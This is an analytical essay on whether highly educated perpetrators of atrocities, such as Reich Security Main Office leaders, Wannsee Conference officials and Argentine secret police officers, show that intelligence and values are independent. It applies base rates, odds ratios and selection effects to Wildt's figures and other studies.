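# Selection effects and base rates in arguing from educated perpetrators to the independence of intelligence and values

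## The inference from educated perpetrators to the independence of intelligence and goals

The orthogonality thesis, a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, holds that an agent's intelligence and its ultimate goals are separate matters, so a very capable machine could have a trivial or terrible aim. Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Stuart Armstrong defended a narrower version at length in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), beginning with the case of human beings.

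Armstrong observes that scientists and mathematicians are the stock example of clever people, and that their morals have been "all over the map". He describes Darwin as humanitarian, Wernher von Braun as amoral, Edison as belligerent in business and Newton as vindictive. He adds that few scientists ever had the chance to do real evil, but he names four. Oswald Teichmüller was a German mathematician and Nazi activist who led a student boycott of a Jewish professor's lectures. Philipp Lenard won a Nobel Prize in physics and campaigned against "Jewish physics". Ted Kaczynski, an American mathematician, killed three people with home-made bombs. Shirō Ishii, an army doctor, ran Japan's biological warfare unit and its lethal experiments on prisoners. Armstrong says such examples "hint" that high intelligence has no strong effect on a person's ethics.

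It is a modest word, and the list would not bear a stronger one. Only Ishii clearly fits the usual idea of a perpetrator, meaning a person who planned, ordered or carried out organised killing or comparable harm. Kaczynski worked alone, and Teichmüller and Lenard were agitators. But the argument is easy to restock with worse people. Many of the senior officials, officers and doctors who organised the mass killings of the twentieth century had university degrees, and some had doctorates. Written out, the reasoning from such people to the thesis goes like this:

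1. Certain senior perpetrators held advanced degrees or had scientific careers.
2. So they were highly intelligent.
3. They worked for monstrous ends.
4. So high intelligence does not reliably keep a person from monstrous ends.
5. So intelligence and values are independent among human beings.
6. So intelligence and values are independent in minds of every kind, artificial ones included.

The first four lines are reasonably coherent but have two weaknesses. A degree is only a rough sign of ability, and people can work for an end without wanting it. Armstrong lists "organising the logistics of genocides" among the extreme tasks that some people will perform for pay. A man who schedules deportation trains to keep his salary has done something monstrous, but his goals may be quite ordinary.

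The first serious problem is in the fifth line, which generalizes from a handful of cases to how two traits are related across a population. The sixth extends that claim from humans to all possible minds, though Bostrom regards human minds as a small, tight cluster among the possible ones. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung allows that intelligence and final goals might be independent in AI systems but not in humans. If he is right, the question about AI systems could remain open whatever the human evidence showed.

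### What the thesis states

Bostrom's statement is about possible agents. He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes", meaning that an agent's position on one does not fix its position on the other. An agent of almost any ability could therefore, in principle, have "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, rather than as a means to something else, which is how most people want money and what makes a goal instrumental.

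Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This is narrower than the everyday meaning and far from wisdom. He illustrates this with the moral philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is wholly indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be a superb planner, and planning is the ability at issue.

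The thesis also allows that clever agents make good moral reasoners. Dung grants that a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, might write the best ethics papers in the world, but it might still not care what they concluded. This distinction between understanding morality and caring about it also matters for human cases, since a perpetrator with a doctorate in law may have understood the moral objections perfectly well.

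The words "more or less" allow some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong also excludes goals so complex that consulting them would cripple the agent, but neither author excludes wicked goals.

### Three claims under one name

Readers take at least three different claims from these sentences, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

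The weakest claim is the possibility claim, that high intelligence and bad goals can occur together. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, a 2025 paper, similarly describes the thesis as saying that great skill in means-ends reasoning guarantees no particular final goal, including human welfare. One clear case is enough to establish the possibility claim, and more cases add nothing to it. A case is clear only if the person was good at planning and prediction and wanted the bad thing for its own sake. Armstrong uses the same logic later in his paper, where he argues that if any human ever had a goal, however pathological or bizarre, then people able to build human-level AI could build one with that goal.

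A second claim concerns how widely goals can vary. Armstrong concedes that his arguments do not prove the thesis for machines that people could build, and for those he defends a weaker version: high intelligence "provides extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have". To support this from human lives, one would have to show that the goals of very intelligent people vary about as widely as everyone else's. One would also have to look for goals that occur among people of ordinary ability but never among the ablest. A list of war criminals covers only a small part of the range. Armstrong's opening list, which includes Darwin, Einstein, Newton and Ishii, suits the purpose better, although a dozen or so famous men are not a representative sample.

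The strongest version is the no-correlation claim, that intelligence and values are statistically unrelated in some stated population, so that knowing how intelligent a person is does not help predict what the person values. No list of cases, however long, can establish this. If highly intelligent people were half as likely as others to take part in a massacre, some would still take part, and someone could still list them. Establishing the claim requires comparing rates, which means counting how many highly intelligent people became perpetrators and how many did not, and doing the same for everyone else. It also requires specifying the population, because two traits can be unrelated among all adults but related among cabinet ministers.

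If intelligence and values are independent, perpetrators should be exactly as educated as comparable people. Finding that they were *better* educated would count against independence, because it would mean that education and atrocity go together. People who argue from educated perpetrators seem to start by expecting perpetrators to be ignorant, and then to take the failure of that expectation as proof that there is no relationship at all. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, reads the Nazi case in the opposite direction, as evidence that intelligence and decency do tend to go together.

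Some of the confusion comes from the original wording. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on an effective altruism forum, points out that many people with statistical training take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". It finds the same ambiguity in Armstrong's phrase "extremely little constraint", which could mean that very few pairings of high intelligence and motive are impossible, as he probably intended, or that high intelligence is about equally common with every motive. The post's author polled readers on what the thesis implies, and 14 of 16 chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. Both samples are tiny, and a comment under the second poll may have swayed the voting, but informed readers evidently disagree about what the thesis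 means.

As a result, critics and defenders often argue about different claims. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the thesis because it assumes an "absolute separation" between intelligence and values, whereas evolved intelligence is full of values from the start, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs. That may well be true of organisms, but it does not affect the possibility claim, which requires only that some very intelligent agents have bad goals. Dung notes that even if a superintelligence would very likely have good goals, this would, strictly speaking, be compatible with what Bostrom wrote, though it would go against the spirit of the thesis and undermine the arguments for danger based on it.

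### The opposite inference

The possibility claim is weak, but Armstrong considers it worth proving because people deny it surprisingly often. They argue that any sufficiently intelligent being would have to behave morally, and a single counterexample is enough to refute a claim about *any* such being.

The psychologists Simon Myers and Jim Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), measured how readily people infer morality from intelligence. They ran nine preregistered studies with 3,895 mostly British participants. In one study, 695 people read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Some read that expert tests had put the agent's intelligence extremely high, others that the tests had put it very low, and the rest read about high or low morality instead. Those who read that the agent was highly intelligent rated it as more moral than those who read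 that its intelligence was low, whether it was the man or the AI. In a second design, people rated an agent of low intelligence, then rated it again after reading that a pill or a breakthrough in machine learning had made it enormously more intelligent. Their morality ratings rose, and rose more for the AI.

One objection is that an intelligent agent would know more about moral rules, and that participants may have meant only this. Myers and Everett therefore told later participants to think of intelligence purely as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, which is close to Bostrom's sense. They also measured moral competence (understanding norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining judgments) separately from moral motivation (wanting to help, to avoid harm and to be fair). Among 353 people, the described level of intelligence accounted for half of the variation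 in competence ratings and 16% of the variation in motivation ratings, with the other factors in the design set aside. In the next study, a boost in intelligence raised the AI's rated motivation by about one standard deviation, and the man's by about half as much. So people expected the more capable machine both to understand morality better and to care more about it.

People generally trusted the AI more when it was described as more intelligent. They rated it as more dangerous in some studies, less dangerous in a couple, and equally dangerous in others.

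All of these findings are self-reports about short written descriptions. They measure what people expect, so they are not evidence of how intelligence and goals actually relate. Myers and Everett also note that, among AI systems now in use, the more capable ones tend to match human moral judgments better. They attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, which would mean that intelligence does not produce the correlation.

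The studies suggest why educated perpetrators make such an impression. Someone who expects intelligent people to be good will find a murderous professor shocking, and will rightly conclude that intelligence doesn't guarantee goodness. But it is a mistake to infer from this alone that the two are unrelated.

### Base rates and a rival explanation

Checking that last step requires the base rate, which is how common a trait is in the population from which a group came. Suppose a nurse looks through the records of 100 injured cyclists, finds that 60 of them wore helmets, and concludes that helmets make no difference. She has left out how many of the town's cyclists wear helmets. If 80% do, then 60 is a low number and helmets look protective, but if only 30% do, the same count is alarmingly high.

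She compares the injured with the town's cyclists, who are her comparison group. A different group, such as cyclists who ride the same roads at the same hours, might give a different answer. Researchers often report the result as an odds ratio, which is the odds of a trait in one group divided by its odds in the other. Among the injured, the odds of wearing a helmet are 60 to 40, or 1.5. In the town where 80% of cyclists wear one, the odds are 80 to 20, or 4. The odds ratio is therefore about 0.38, where 1 would mean no difference between the groups.

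If a racing club opens next to the hospital and requires its members to wear helmets, the share of injured cyclists with helmets could soon rise to 95 in 100, because racers crash far more often than commuters do. The count would be accurate. The share would be high because the club's rule put helmets on the people most likely to crash, not because helmets had become dangerous. This is a selection effect, a pattern in a sample that comes from how its members got into it.

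University degrees may work in the same way. Organising a large-scale atrocity requires an office, a staff and the authority to give orders. If graduates hold far more than their share of leading positions of every kind, in health ministries and railways as much as in the security police, they will also hold more than their share of the positions from which people organise atrocities. A hypothetical country could have degrees for one adult in fifty but four in five senior officials. Its government picks twenty senior officials at random and orders them to arrange a massacre, and all of them comply. About sixteen will be graduates, a share forty times that among adults, even though education had no influence on who took part.

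Armstrong makes a related point in a footnote. He remarks that famous people are generally those whose own society allowed them to rise, so a book of their biographies shows an already narrowed range of motives. Anyone who led a state's killing had to pass both this filter on motives and the filter on schooling just described.

The rival explanation doesn't affect the possibility claim, since an intelligent perpetrator is still intelligent however he got his post. But it removes the reason to be impressed by the proportion of graduates among perpetrators. It also predicts, in a way historians can check, that the leaders of an atrocity should be much better educated than the adult population as a whole, but about as well educated as officials of equal rank who had no part in it.

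## What the share of graduates among perpetrators shows without a comparison group

In September 1939 Heinrich Himmler, head of the SS and the German police, merged the secret police, the criminal police and the SS intelligence service into the Reich Security Main Office in Berlin. Its leaders organised the murder of Europe's Jews. Many also commanded the Einsatzgruppen, the mobile units that shot Jews and other civilians in occupied Poland and the Soviet Union. In *Generation des Unbedingten* (2002), later translated as *An Uncompromising Generation*, the historian Michael Wildt reconstructed the lives of 221 of these leaders. All were high-ranking perpetrators who served as heads of office, group leaders or departmental officials.

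*The Evolution, Structure, & Membership of the RSHA*, an online account by the Holocaust Education & Archive Research Team drawn largely from an article by Wildt, reports that about 3,000 people worked at the headquarters and that about 400 men and one woman held the top posts. Of the 221 people in Wildt's sample, two thirds (about 147) had completed a university degree, including the one third of the sample (about 74) who held a doctorate. The remaining 74 or so had no degree. More than half of the graduates had studied law or political science, and about 22% a humanities subject such as history or German literature.

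The best known of these men is Otto Ohlendorf, a trained economist. He told the Nuremberg court in 1946 that the unit he led had killed 90,000 people, and one of the American prosecutors remembered his precision and apparent intelligence fifty years later. Wildt wanted to explain how such people came to do what they did, and to correct an older picture of them. Just after the war, Eugen Kogon, a former prisoner in the Buchenwald concentration camp, had described SS men as primitive, badly educated people who could not hold down a normal job. According to Behrends's review of the book, *Besprechungen und Anzeigen* (2003), Wildt was also arguing against the image of a murderous but faceless bureaucracy. One of his cases is Erich Ehrlinger, a lawyer who took up a gun himself at Babi Yar, the ravine in Kyiv where German units shot tens of thousands of Jews.

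The share of graduates alone is enough for Wildt's purpose, because a leadership with 147 graduates does not fit Kogon's description, however many graduates there were elsewhere in Germany. But that number matters when someone uses the share as evidence of how education, or intelligence, is related to atrocity.

### One third becomes one half

The share of leaders with doctorates is an example of a figure that changes as writers repeat it. The Holocaust Education & Archive Research Team gives it as one third of the leaders, or 50% of those who had studied. Both figures are right, since 74 of the 221 leaders had doctorates and 147 had studied. In *Knowing No Limits*, another review of Wildt's book, Arndt (2007) writes that two thirds of the leaders attended a university and "50 percent received doctorates", without saying half of whom. Most readers will probably take this to mean half of the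 leaders.

That would be about 111 people, some 37 more than the number who held doctorates. One third means odds of 1 to 2 and one half means odds of 1 to 1, so the misreading doubles both the odds and any odds ratio calculated from them, whatever the comparison group.

The share with degrees is also uncertain. The Holocaust Education & Archive Research Team states in one passage that two thirds of the leaders completed a degree and in another that two thirds attended a university. Both figures can be exact only if everyone who attended graduated. *Generation of the Unbound* (2002), a short description of the project by Wildt's own institute, the Hamburg Institute for Social Research, reports only that a majority had degrees and "many" had doctorates. If only slightly more than half of the 221 graduated, the odds of a degree among them were about 1 to 1 rather than 2 to 1, and the odds ratios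 calculated from two thirds are about twice as high as they should be. An error of that size would change one of the two comparisons below quite a lot and the other only a little.

### The empty column

To say how education and atrocity are related, one needs four numbers. The usual citation of Wildt supplies two of them.

| | Leaders in Wildt's sample | Everyone else in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
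| University graduates | about 147 | ? |
| Non-graduates | about 74 | ? |

The right-hand column, for people who did not run the Reich Security Main Office, is empty, and ordinary adjectives make this easy to overlook. *Remarks on Premeditation and Blind Hatred*, also a review of Wildt, calls the leaders "a selected elite of unusually well educated, capable and ambitious men". "Unusually" implies a comparison with other people. The description is certainly correct if those people are German men in general, but it could easily be wrong if they are senior officials at the Finance Ministry.

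Reviewers sometimes notice a missing comparison group when the trait is something other than education. In a similar study of academics and lawyers in the SS, the historian Christian Ingrao traced their outlook to growing up in Germany during and after the First World War. Sorvillo (2015), in a review of Ingrao's *Believe & Destroy*, objects that he does not make clear why other groups with similar experiences of that war took a different path. The same objection applies to Wildt's finding that 77% of the leaders were born after 1900, since millions of other Germans were born in those years too.

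The left-hand column also depends on who counts as a perpetrator. Ziegler (1990), in *Nazi Germany's New Aristocracy*, studied prewar SS officers in general and found that they came from all walks of life, with university graduates serving beside former gardeners, mechanics and office clerks. Including those officers in the left-hand column would presumably lower its share of graduates. With only Wildt's leaders in that column, the officers are counted on the right among "everyone else", along with camp guards and the policemen who did much of the shooting. The table therefore compares the heads of one office with the rest of the population, including other perpetrators.

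Without the right-hand column, nobody can work out how likely an educated person was to become a perpetrator. Wildt's two thirds is an estimate of P(graduate | perpetrator), the probability that a person is a graduate *given* that he is a perpetrator. The question about educated people concerns P(perpetrator | graduate), which reverses the condition. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(perpetrator | graduate) = P(graduate | perpetrator) × P(perpetrator) ÷ P(graduate)

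Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of a population of 15 million men, or 300,000, are graduates, and that the only perpetrators are Wildt's 221. Then P(perpetrator) is 221 in 15 million, or about 1 in 68,000. Multiplying this by two thirds, the share of graduates among perpetrators, and dividing by 0.02, their share of the population, gives a graduate's chance of being a perpetrator as about 1 in 2,000. For a man without a degree, the chance is 74 in 14.7 million, or about 1 in 200,000. So a graduate in this population is very unlikely to be a perpetrator, even though two thirds of the perpetrators have degrees.

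The figure of 300,000 is roughly realistic. German History in Documents and Images' *Enrollment in Academic Institutions of Higher Education (1914-1943/44)* lists 134,767 students in the summer of 1931, its highest count. Wildt's 147 graduates equal about 1 in 900 of that number. Most of the leaders were born between 1900 and 1912 and would have studied mainly between 1919 and the early 1930s. The summer counts of male students from 1919 to 1933 add up to about 1.5 million. If students stayed five years on average, that is roughly 300,000 different men, although not all of them will have finished.

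Many graduates outside this one office were perpetrators too. If there were a hundred times as many as Wildt counted, spread across the ministries, the army and the hospitals, about 1 graduate in 20 would have been a perpetrator, which is appalling but far below two thirds.

### The whole population as the comparison group

An odds ratio is easier to get than the full table because it requires only the share of graduates among the leaders and in the population, not the population's size. Among the leaders, the odds of having a degree are 2 to 1. If 2% of the population has degrees, the odds there are 2 to 98. Dividing the first by the second shows that the leaders' odds of having a degree were about 98 times the population's.

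The 2% is a guess, and German statistics of the time offer little to replace it. In the plan for publishing the 1933 census, the Statistisches Reichsamt's *Die Ergebnisse der Volks-, Berufs- und Betriebszählung vom 16. Juni 1933*, the population tables sort people by age, marital status, religion, nationality and mother tongue, but not by schooling. A later estimate has to be used instead. *Bildungsstatistische Ergebnisse der Volkszählungen der DDR 1950 bis 1981* (Köhler, Rochow and Schulze, 2001) contains the education tables from the East German censuses, and the census of December 1981 has a separate line for people aged 70 and over. They were born in 1911 or earlier, so they are close in age to most of Wildt's leaders. Of the 618,008 men in that group, 12,827 (2.1%) had a university degree. With this figure in place of the 2%, the odds ratio is 94.

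The 1981 East German figure is probably too low for the Germany of 1939, because graduates had left for the West in disproportionate numbers. Köhler and colleagues point out that in 1961 the share of graduates was far higher among Germans who had come from East Germany than among local West Germans. On the other hand, graduates may live longer than other people, which would raise the figure. Even if the true share was twice as high, at 4.2%, the odds ratio would still be about 46.

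The choice of census group matters about as much. Among East German men aged 65 to 69, who were slightly younger than most of the leaders, 3.6% had degrees, which gives an odds ratio of 53. Including women among those aged 70 and over lowers the share to 0.9% and raises the odds ratio to 213. Men are the better comparison group, because Germany kept women out of its universities until late in the nineteenth century and almost entirely out of its police leadership, so much of the 213 reflects the exclusion of women. Compared with men, an odds ratio anywhere from about 45 to 100 is defensible, and it would still be at least in the twenties if only half of the leaders had graduated.

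A figure that looks low can also be high relative to the base rate. The Holocaust Education & Archive Research Team reports that "only about one quarter" of the leaders came from families with a university background, and describes the office as a place for social climbers. Most of the leaders had indeed risen socially. But if 2% of German men in general had fathers with degrees, the leaders came from educated homes at more than twelve times the general rate.

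### Officials of equal rank as the comparison group

Comparing the leaders with other senior officials gives a very different result. Suppose 70% of officials in equivalent posts elsewhere in the German state had degrees. Their odds of having a degree would be 70 to 30, or 2.33, and the odds ratio for the leaders would be 2 divided by 2.33, or 0.86. On this assumption, the men who ran the Reich Security Main Office were slightly less likely to be graduates than their peers.

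The 70% is also a guess, and there is no census figure to replace this one. The answer depends entirely on the share of graduates among officials of equal rank in other ministries, which neither Arndt nor the Holocaust Education & Archive Research Team gives.

| Comparison group | Share with a degree | Odds ratio for the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| All adults (assumed share) | 2% | 98 |
| East German men aged 70 and over, 1981 | 2.1% | 94 |
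| East German men aged 65 to 69, 1981 | 3.6% | 53 |
| East Germans of both sexes aged 70 and over, 1981 | 0.9% | 213 |
| Officials of equal rank (assumed share) | 50% | 2.0 |
| Officials of equal rank (assumed share) | 70% | 0.86 |
| Officials of equal rank (assumed share) | 80% | 0.5 |

Changing the 2% to 3% hardly matters, because the odds ratio stays very large. When the comparison is with officials, raising their assumed share of graduates from 50% to 80% turns an excess of graduates among Wildt's leaders into a shortage, with no difference at exactly two thirds. Uncertainty about how many of the leaders who attended university also finished becomes serious in this comparison. If only half of them had graduated, the odds ratio against officials with a 70% share would fall from 0.86 to 0.43.

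Chance adds some further uncertainty because the group includes only 221 leaders. Even if historians knew that exactly 70% of comparable officials had degrees, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, roughly the range of values that chance alone leaves plausible, would run from about 0.6 to 1.1. That range includes 1, so the data would not rule out that leaders and other officials had the same odds of having a degree.

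Officials may not be the right comparison group for all of the leaders. Hans Ehlich and Erwin Weinmann were respected physicians who gave up their practices to join the SS. The natural comparison group for them might be other physicians. Every physician has a degree, so having one could not distinguish those who joined from those who did not. A historian would need to compare them on some other trait, such as membership of the Nazi student association, in which many of the leaders had been active.

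### What independence would have looked like

If the regime had filled its 221 leading posts by drawing lots among German men, education would have made no difference to who took part. At a base rate of 2.1%, about five of the leaders would have been graduates. Finding five graduates would have been good evidence that education and participation were independent among German men, but Wildt found about 147.

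So the two-thirds figure counts against the no-correlation claim it is cited to support. If a degree stands in for intelligence and a post in this office for bad values, the two were very strongly correlated among German men. A man with a degree was about 32 times as likely as the average man to be one of the leaders. Read naively, this would mean that education promotes atrocity.

Few people would accept this, because, as noted earlier, a man needed a senior post to do harm of this kind. If every leader came out of a larger pool of senior officials, the comparison between graduates and non-graduates splits exactly into two factors. The first is how much more likely graduates were to become senior officials of any kind. The second is how much more likely graduates who were already senior officials were to become leaders of the Reich Security Main Office. With 2.1% of men and 70% of officials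 holding degrees, the multiplication is:

110 × 0.86 ≈ 94

On these assumptions, access to high office accounts for slightly more than the whole excess of graduates. The factor of 110 would apply equally to the senior staff of a ministry that never harmed anyone. Only the factor of 0.86 bears on whether education makes a person more or less willing to take part, and it depends on a guess about the share of officials with degrees. If half of the officials had degrees, the same 94 would split into 47 × 2, and if 80% did, into 189 × 0.5.

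The share of graduates among perpetrators is not enough to establish whether graduates were more or less likely than others to take part. Two imaginary governments each have 1,000 senior officials and invite all of them to join a murderous new department. In the first government, 800 of the officials are graduates. If 10% of the graduates and 20% of the non-graduates accept, the department has 80 graduates and 40 non-graduates. In the second government, 500 of the officials are graduates. If 20% of the graduates and 10% of the non-graduates accept, the department has 100 graduates and 50 non-graduates. Graduates are half as likely as non-graduates to accept in the first government and twice as likely in the second, but a historian who studied only the department's members would find that two thirds were graduates in both cases.

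## How states fill their leading posts with graduates

In 1920s Germany, hardly anyone became a judge or a senior ministry official without first studying law. This custom was much older than National Socialism, and it explains much of why the officials who later helped organise genocide so often had degrees.

### From law student to senior official

*Lawyers in Germany and Austria*, by Freidenreich and Rowekamp, describes how Germans entered the legal profession. A student completed a full-time university course and sat the first state examination. He then normally spent three years as a Referendar, or law clerk, in a courtroom or law office before sitting a second state examination. If he passed, he became an Assessor, an unpaid probationer, and could go into private practice or apply for a permanent post as a judge. Germans could not become lawyers through a clerkship or night school,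 as Americans of the period sometimes could. Future administrators followed a similar path and did part of their training in government departments.

Governments wanted lawyers even for work that had little to do with the courts. Schweinburg explains in *Law Training in Continental Europe*, a study written for American readers during the Second World War, that law professors taught the history and concepts of law and gave much less attention to the rules then in force. They hoped to produce graduates who could approach any problem systematically. Banks, railways and industrial firms favoured these graduates too. In nineteenth-century France, reformers tried and failed to break the monopoly of legal education over the higher civil service, while reformers in Germany and Austria barely tried.

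A man without a degree was therefore excluded from most senior posts by his mid-twenties. When a government later gave a ministry a criminal task, nearly all the senior people available to carry it out had been to university.

A lawyer did not need a doctorate to enter the state's service. Freidenreich and Rowekamp write that German lawyers "generally" had a doctorate in law, but they give no figure. They also write that Marie Munk and Margarete Berent took law doctorates before the First World War, when the state examinations were closed to women, and could open their practices only after passing the examinations in the 1920s. The rules explain why a senior official had studied law, but those who also took a doctorate did so out of custom and ambition.

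Erich Neumann had completed his education and reached senior rank before anyone asked him to take part in persecution. According to the short biographies in the House of the Wannsee Conference's *The participants of the Wannsee Conference*, he studied law and economics at three universities and entered the Prussian Interior Ministry as an Assessor in 1920. He moved to the Ministry of Commerce, ran a rural district for a time, and became a permanent secretary in September 1932, four months before Hitler became chancellor. Whoever promoted him before 1933 was looking for an administrator. He joined the Nazi Party in May 1933. In 1936 he moved to Hermann Göring's office for the Four Year Plan, which directed the war economy, and in November 1938 he took part in a meeting on the expropriation of Jewish businesses.

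### The Wannsee Conference

On 20 January 1942 Neumann was one of fifteen officials who met in a villa on the Wannsee, a lake in Berlin, to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. Reinhard Heydrich, head of the Reich Security Main Office, had called the meeting. Writers on the Holocaust often mention, correctly, that eight of the fifteen had doctorates. Jasch and Kreutzmüller give the same figure in *The Participants* and add that ten of the men had been to university. They warn that a doctorate in law or philosophy was considerably easier to get in the 1920s than it is today.

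The individual biographies show where the doctorates were. Six were in law. Alfred Meyer's was in political science, and Georg Leibbrandt had studied theology, philosophy and economics. Sorting the fifteen by employer produces a surprisingly uneven picture:

| Employer | Men present | Had been to university | Had a doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministries, other civil offices and the Party Chancellery | 9 | 8 | 6 |
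| SS and police | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 10 | 8 |

Most of the graduates at the Wannsee Conference came from the ministries. Heydrich, Heinrich Müller and Adolf Eichmann had no degrees, although they had more to do with running the genocide than most of the doctors of law there. Heydrich was a former naval officer. Müller, the head of the Gestapo, had trained as an aircraft mechanic. Eichmann, who organised the deportations, had dropped out of an engineering course and worked as a salesman.

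If the ministries at Wannsee had sent officials of the same rank to a harmless meeting, such as one on the price of potash, most of the nine civilians would have been plausible delegates. They had earned their degrees long before 1942. If two thirds of the people at the harmless meeting had doctorates, the same proportion as among the nine civilians, the odds of having one would be 2 to 1. At Wannsee they were 8 to 7. The odds ratio is about 0.57, so on this estimate a smaller share of people had doctorates at the conference than at an ordinary meeting of senior officials.

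This estimate is rough because it uses some of the participants as a comparison group for all of them, and the number of men is very small. If the eight doctorates were assigned at random among the fifteen men, the SS and police would have two or fewer nearly a quarter of the time. Attendance was also partly accidental. Heydrich had invited a state secretary from the Propaganda Ministry and the senior SS and police commander in occupied Poland, but neither was there. Had they come, the share of doctorates could have been anywhere from 47% to 59%.

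Still, if the estimate for the harmless meeting is wrong, it is probably too low. The only civilian who had not been to university was Martin Luther of the Foreign Office, a former furniture shipper who had not finished secondary school. He got his post through the Nazi Party and his connection with Joachim von Ribbentrop, the foreign minister, and he attended because his department handled anti-Jewish policy. The Foreign Office would probably have sent a career diplomat with a degree to a meeting about potash.

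In *Do Democracies Select More Educated Leaders?* (2011), Timothy Besley and Marta Reynal-Querol studied more than 1,000 national leaders who held office between 1848 and 2004. They found that democracies were more likely than autocracies to have highly educated leaders.

### When a ruler prefers less able subordinates

Entry rules matter most in a settled bureaucracy. A dictator can ignore them when he picks the people closest to him, and he may have reason to avoid the ablest candidates, who are useful to him but also better placed to betray him. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied this problem in *Dictators and Their Viziers*, which the political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

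Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, traces the trade-off between loyalty and competence to what happens to officials after the ruler falls. In his model, a subordinate performs a task, such as running the economy, and chooses how loyal to be. His loyalty affects the ruler's chance of surviving. If the ruler falls, the successor may rehire him. An able official has less to fear from a change of ruler, because the successor will probably want him too. Suppose he has an 80% chance of being rehired and a mediocre colleague has a 20% chance. The colleague is then four times as likely to lose his post if the ruler falls, so he will work harder to keep the ruler in power.

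The ruler must weigh this loyalty against the quality of the work. Zakharov shows that rulers who care more about economic performance choose abler subordinates and have shorter tenures. Rulers choose incompetent subordinates more often when they gain less from competence or care more about the future.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why the ruler's patience matters. With a mediocre subordinate, each year in power is worth 1 to the ruler, and he has a 90% chance of surviving into the next. With an able subordinate, his chance is only 80%. If he values next year at 95% of this one, keeping the mediocre man is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95 × 0.9), or about 6.9 in total. To match that, the able man must make each year worth 6.9 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.8), or about 1.66, which is 66% more than under the mediocre man. If the ruler values next year at only half of this one, the able man has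 to make each year only 9% better.

Repression may make a ruler favour loyal mediocrities even more. Egorov and Sonin (2023) argue in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* that repression reduces the threat to a ruler but raises the stakes, presumably because he has more to fear if he loses power. With more at stake, he puts more weight on loyalty.

If these models are right, the rulers most likely to organise atrocities have a particular reason to pass over able people for posts on which their own survival depends, such as those in the secret police, but they can keep experts in the economics ministry. A writer who collected perpetrators from the ministries would then get a very different impression of perpetrators' abilities from one who collected them from the secret police, even if ability had no effect on anyone's willingness to do harm.

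### Poor performers in the Argentine secret police

The models are hard to test because nobody can easily measure a subordinate's loyalty or his prospects under the next regime. Other theorists have disputed the trade-off itself, arguing that a ruler can hire skilled guards and limit their resources. Scharpf and Gläßel, in *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, instead asked why an official would want to join a secret police force.

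Scharpf and Gläßel studied Intelligence Battalion 601, the army unit at the centre of state terror in Argentina between 1975 and 1983. Its agents spied on citizens and kidnapped thousands of supposed subversives, most of whom the security forces tortured and eventually killed. The battalion's officers came from the army's officer corps, and the army kept good records. Scharpf and Gläßel could therefore list all 4,287 officers who had graduated from the military academy between 1947 and 1975 and identify the 152 who served in the battalion, about 3.5%. The other 4,135 officers are the kind of comparison group that is missing for the Reich Security Main Office.

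The measure of performance was each officer's place in his graduating class, converted to a scale from 0 for the best cadet to 100 for the worst:

graduation rank = (position in class − 1) ÷ (class size − 1) × 100

An officer who finished 26th in a class of 101 scores 25. Academic results and military leadership made up roughly 80% of the academy's final grade, and athletics and discipline made up the rest.

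Officers who graduated lower in their class were more likely to join the battalion. For an otherwise average infantry officer, the estimated probability of serving in it was 2.5% (95% confidence interval 2% to 4%) if he had graduated at the top of his class and 9% (5% to 14%) if he had graduated at the bottom. The higher figure is 3.6 times the lower one, a 260% increase, not the 360% that Scharpf and Gläßel report.

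That is a substantial difference, though "dominate" in the paper's title is a little strong. Even at the very bottom of the class, about nine in ten of these infantry officers never joined the battalion. If the probability of joining rises toward the bottom of the class as the paper's model estimates, about a third of the battalion's infantry officers still came from the upper half.

Scharpf and Gläßel attribute the pattern to the army's promotion system. Officers who repeatedly missed promotion faced forced retirement. Cadets with poor grades rarely got into the advanced schools that led to the higher ranks, so many could see early on that their careers would stall. Secret police work was unpleasant and carried a stigma, which kept officers with better prospects away, but it gave those with poor prospects a chance to prove their commitment.

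The later careers fit this account fairly well. Scharpf and Gläßel matched officers who had served in the battalion with others of similar graduation rank from the same class. The battalion officers stayed in the army 16 months longer on average and retired at higher ranks. Within the battalion, commanders were more likely to place poor performers in the department that carried out kidnappings than in counter-espionage or logistics. Academy grades strongly predicted promotion elsewhere in the army but did not significantly predict it inside the battalion.

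Ideology is harder to rule out than some accounts of the research suggest. The odds of joining the battalion were about 1.7 times as high for infantry officers as for officers outside the infantry and cavalry. Scharpf and Gläßel attribute this to the infantry officers' humbler backgrounds and lack of connections, but they also describe the infantry as the home of the army's nationalists. Officers who had trained under earlier military governments were also more likely to join. Because the general staff decided on requests to serve in the battalion, the records do not distinguish men who wanted to join from men their superiors wanted there.

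The Argentine case is useful for assessing the argument from educated perpetrators mainly because it shows how misleading a count of diplomas would have been. All 152 of these men had graduated from a selective military academy, but they tended to be among its weaker graduates. A historian who looked only at their credentials might have concluded that the killers were an intellectual elite.

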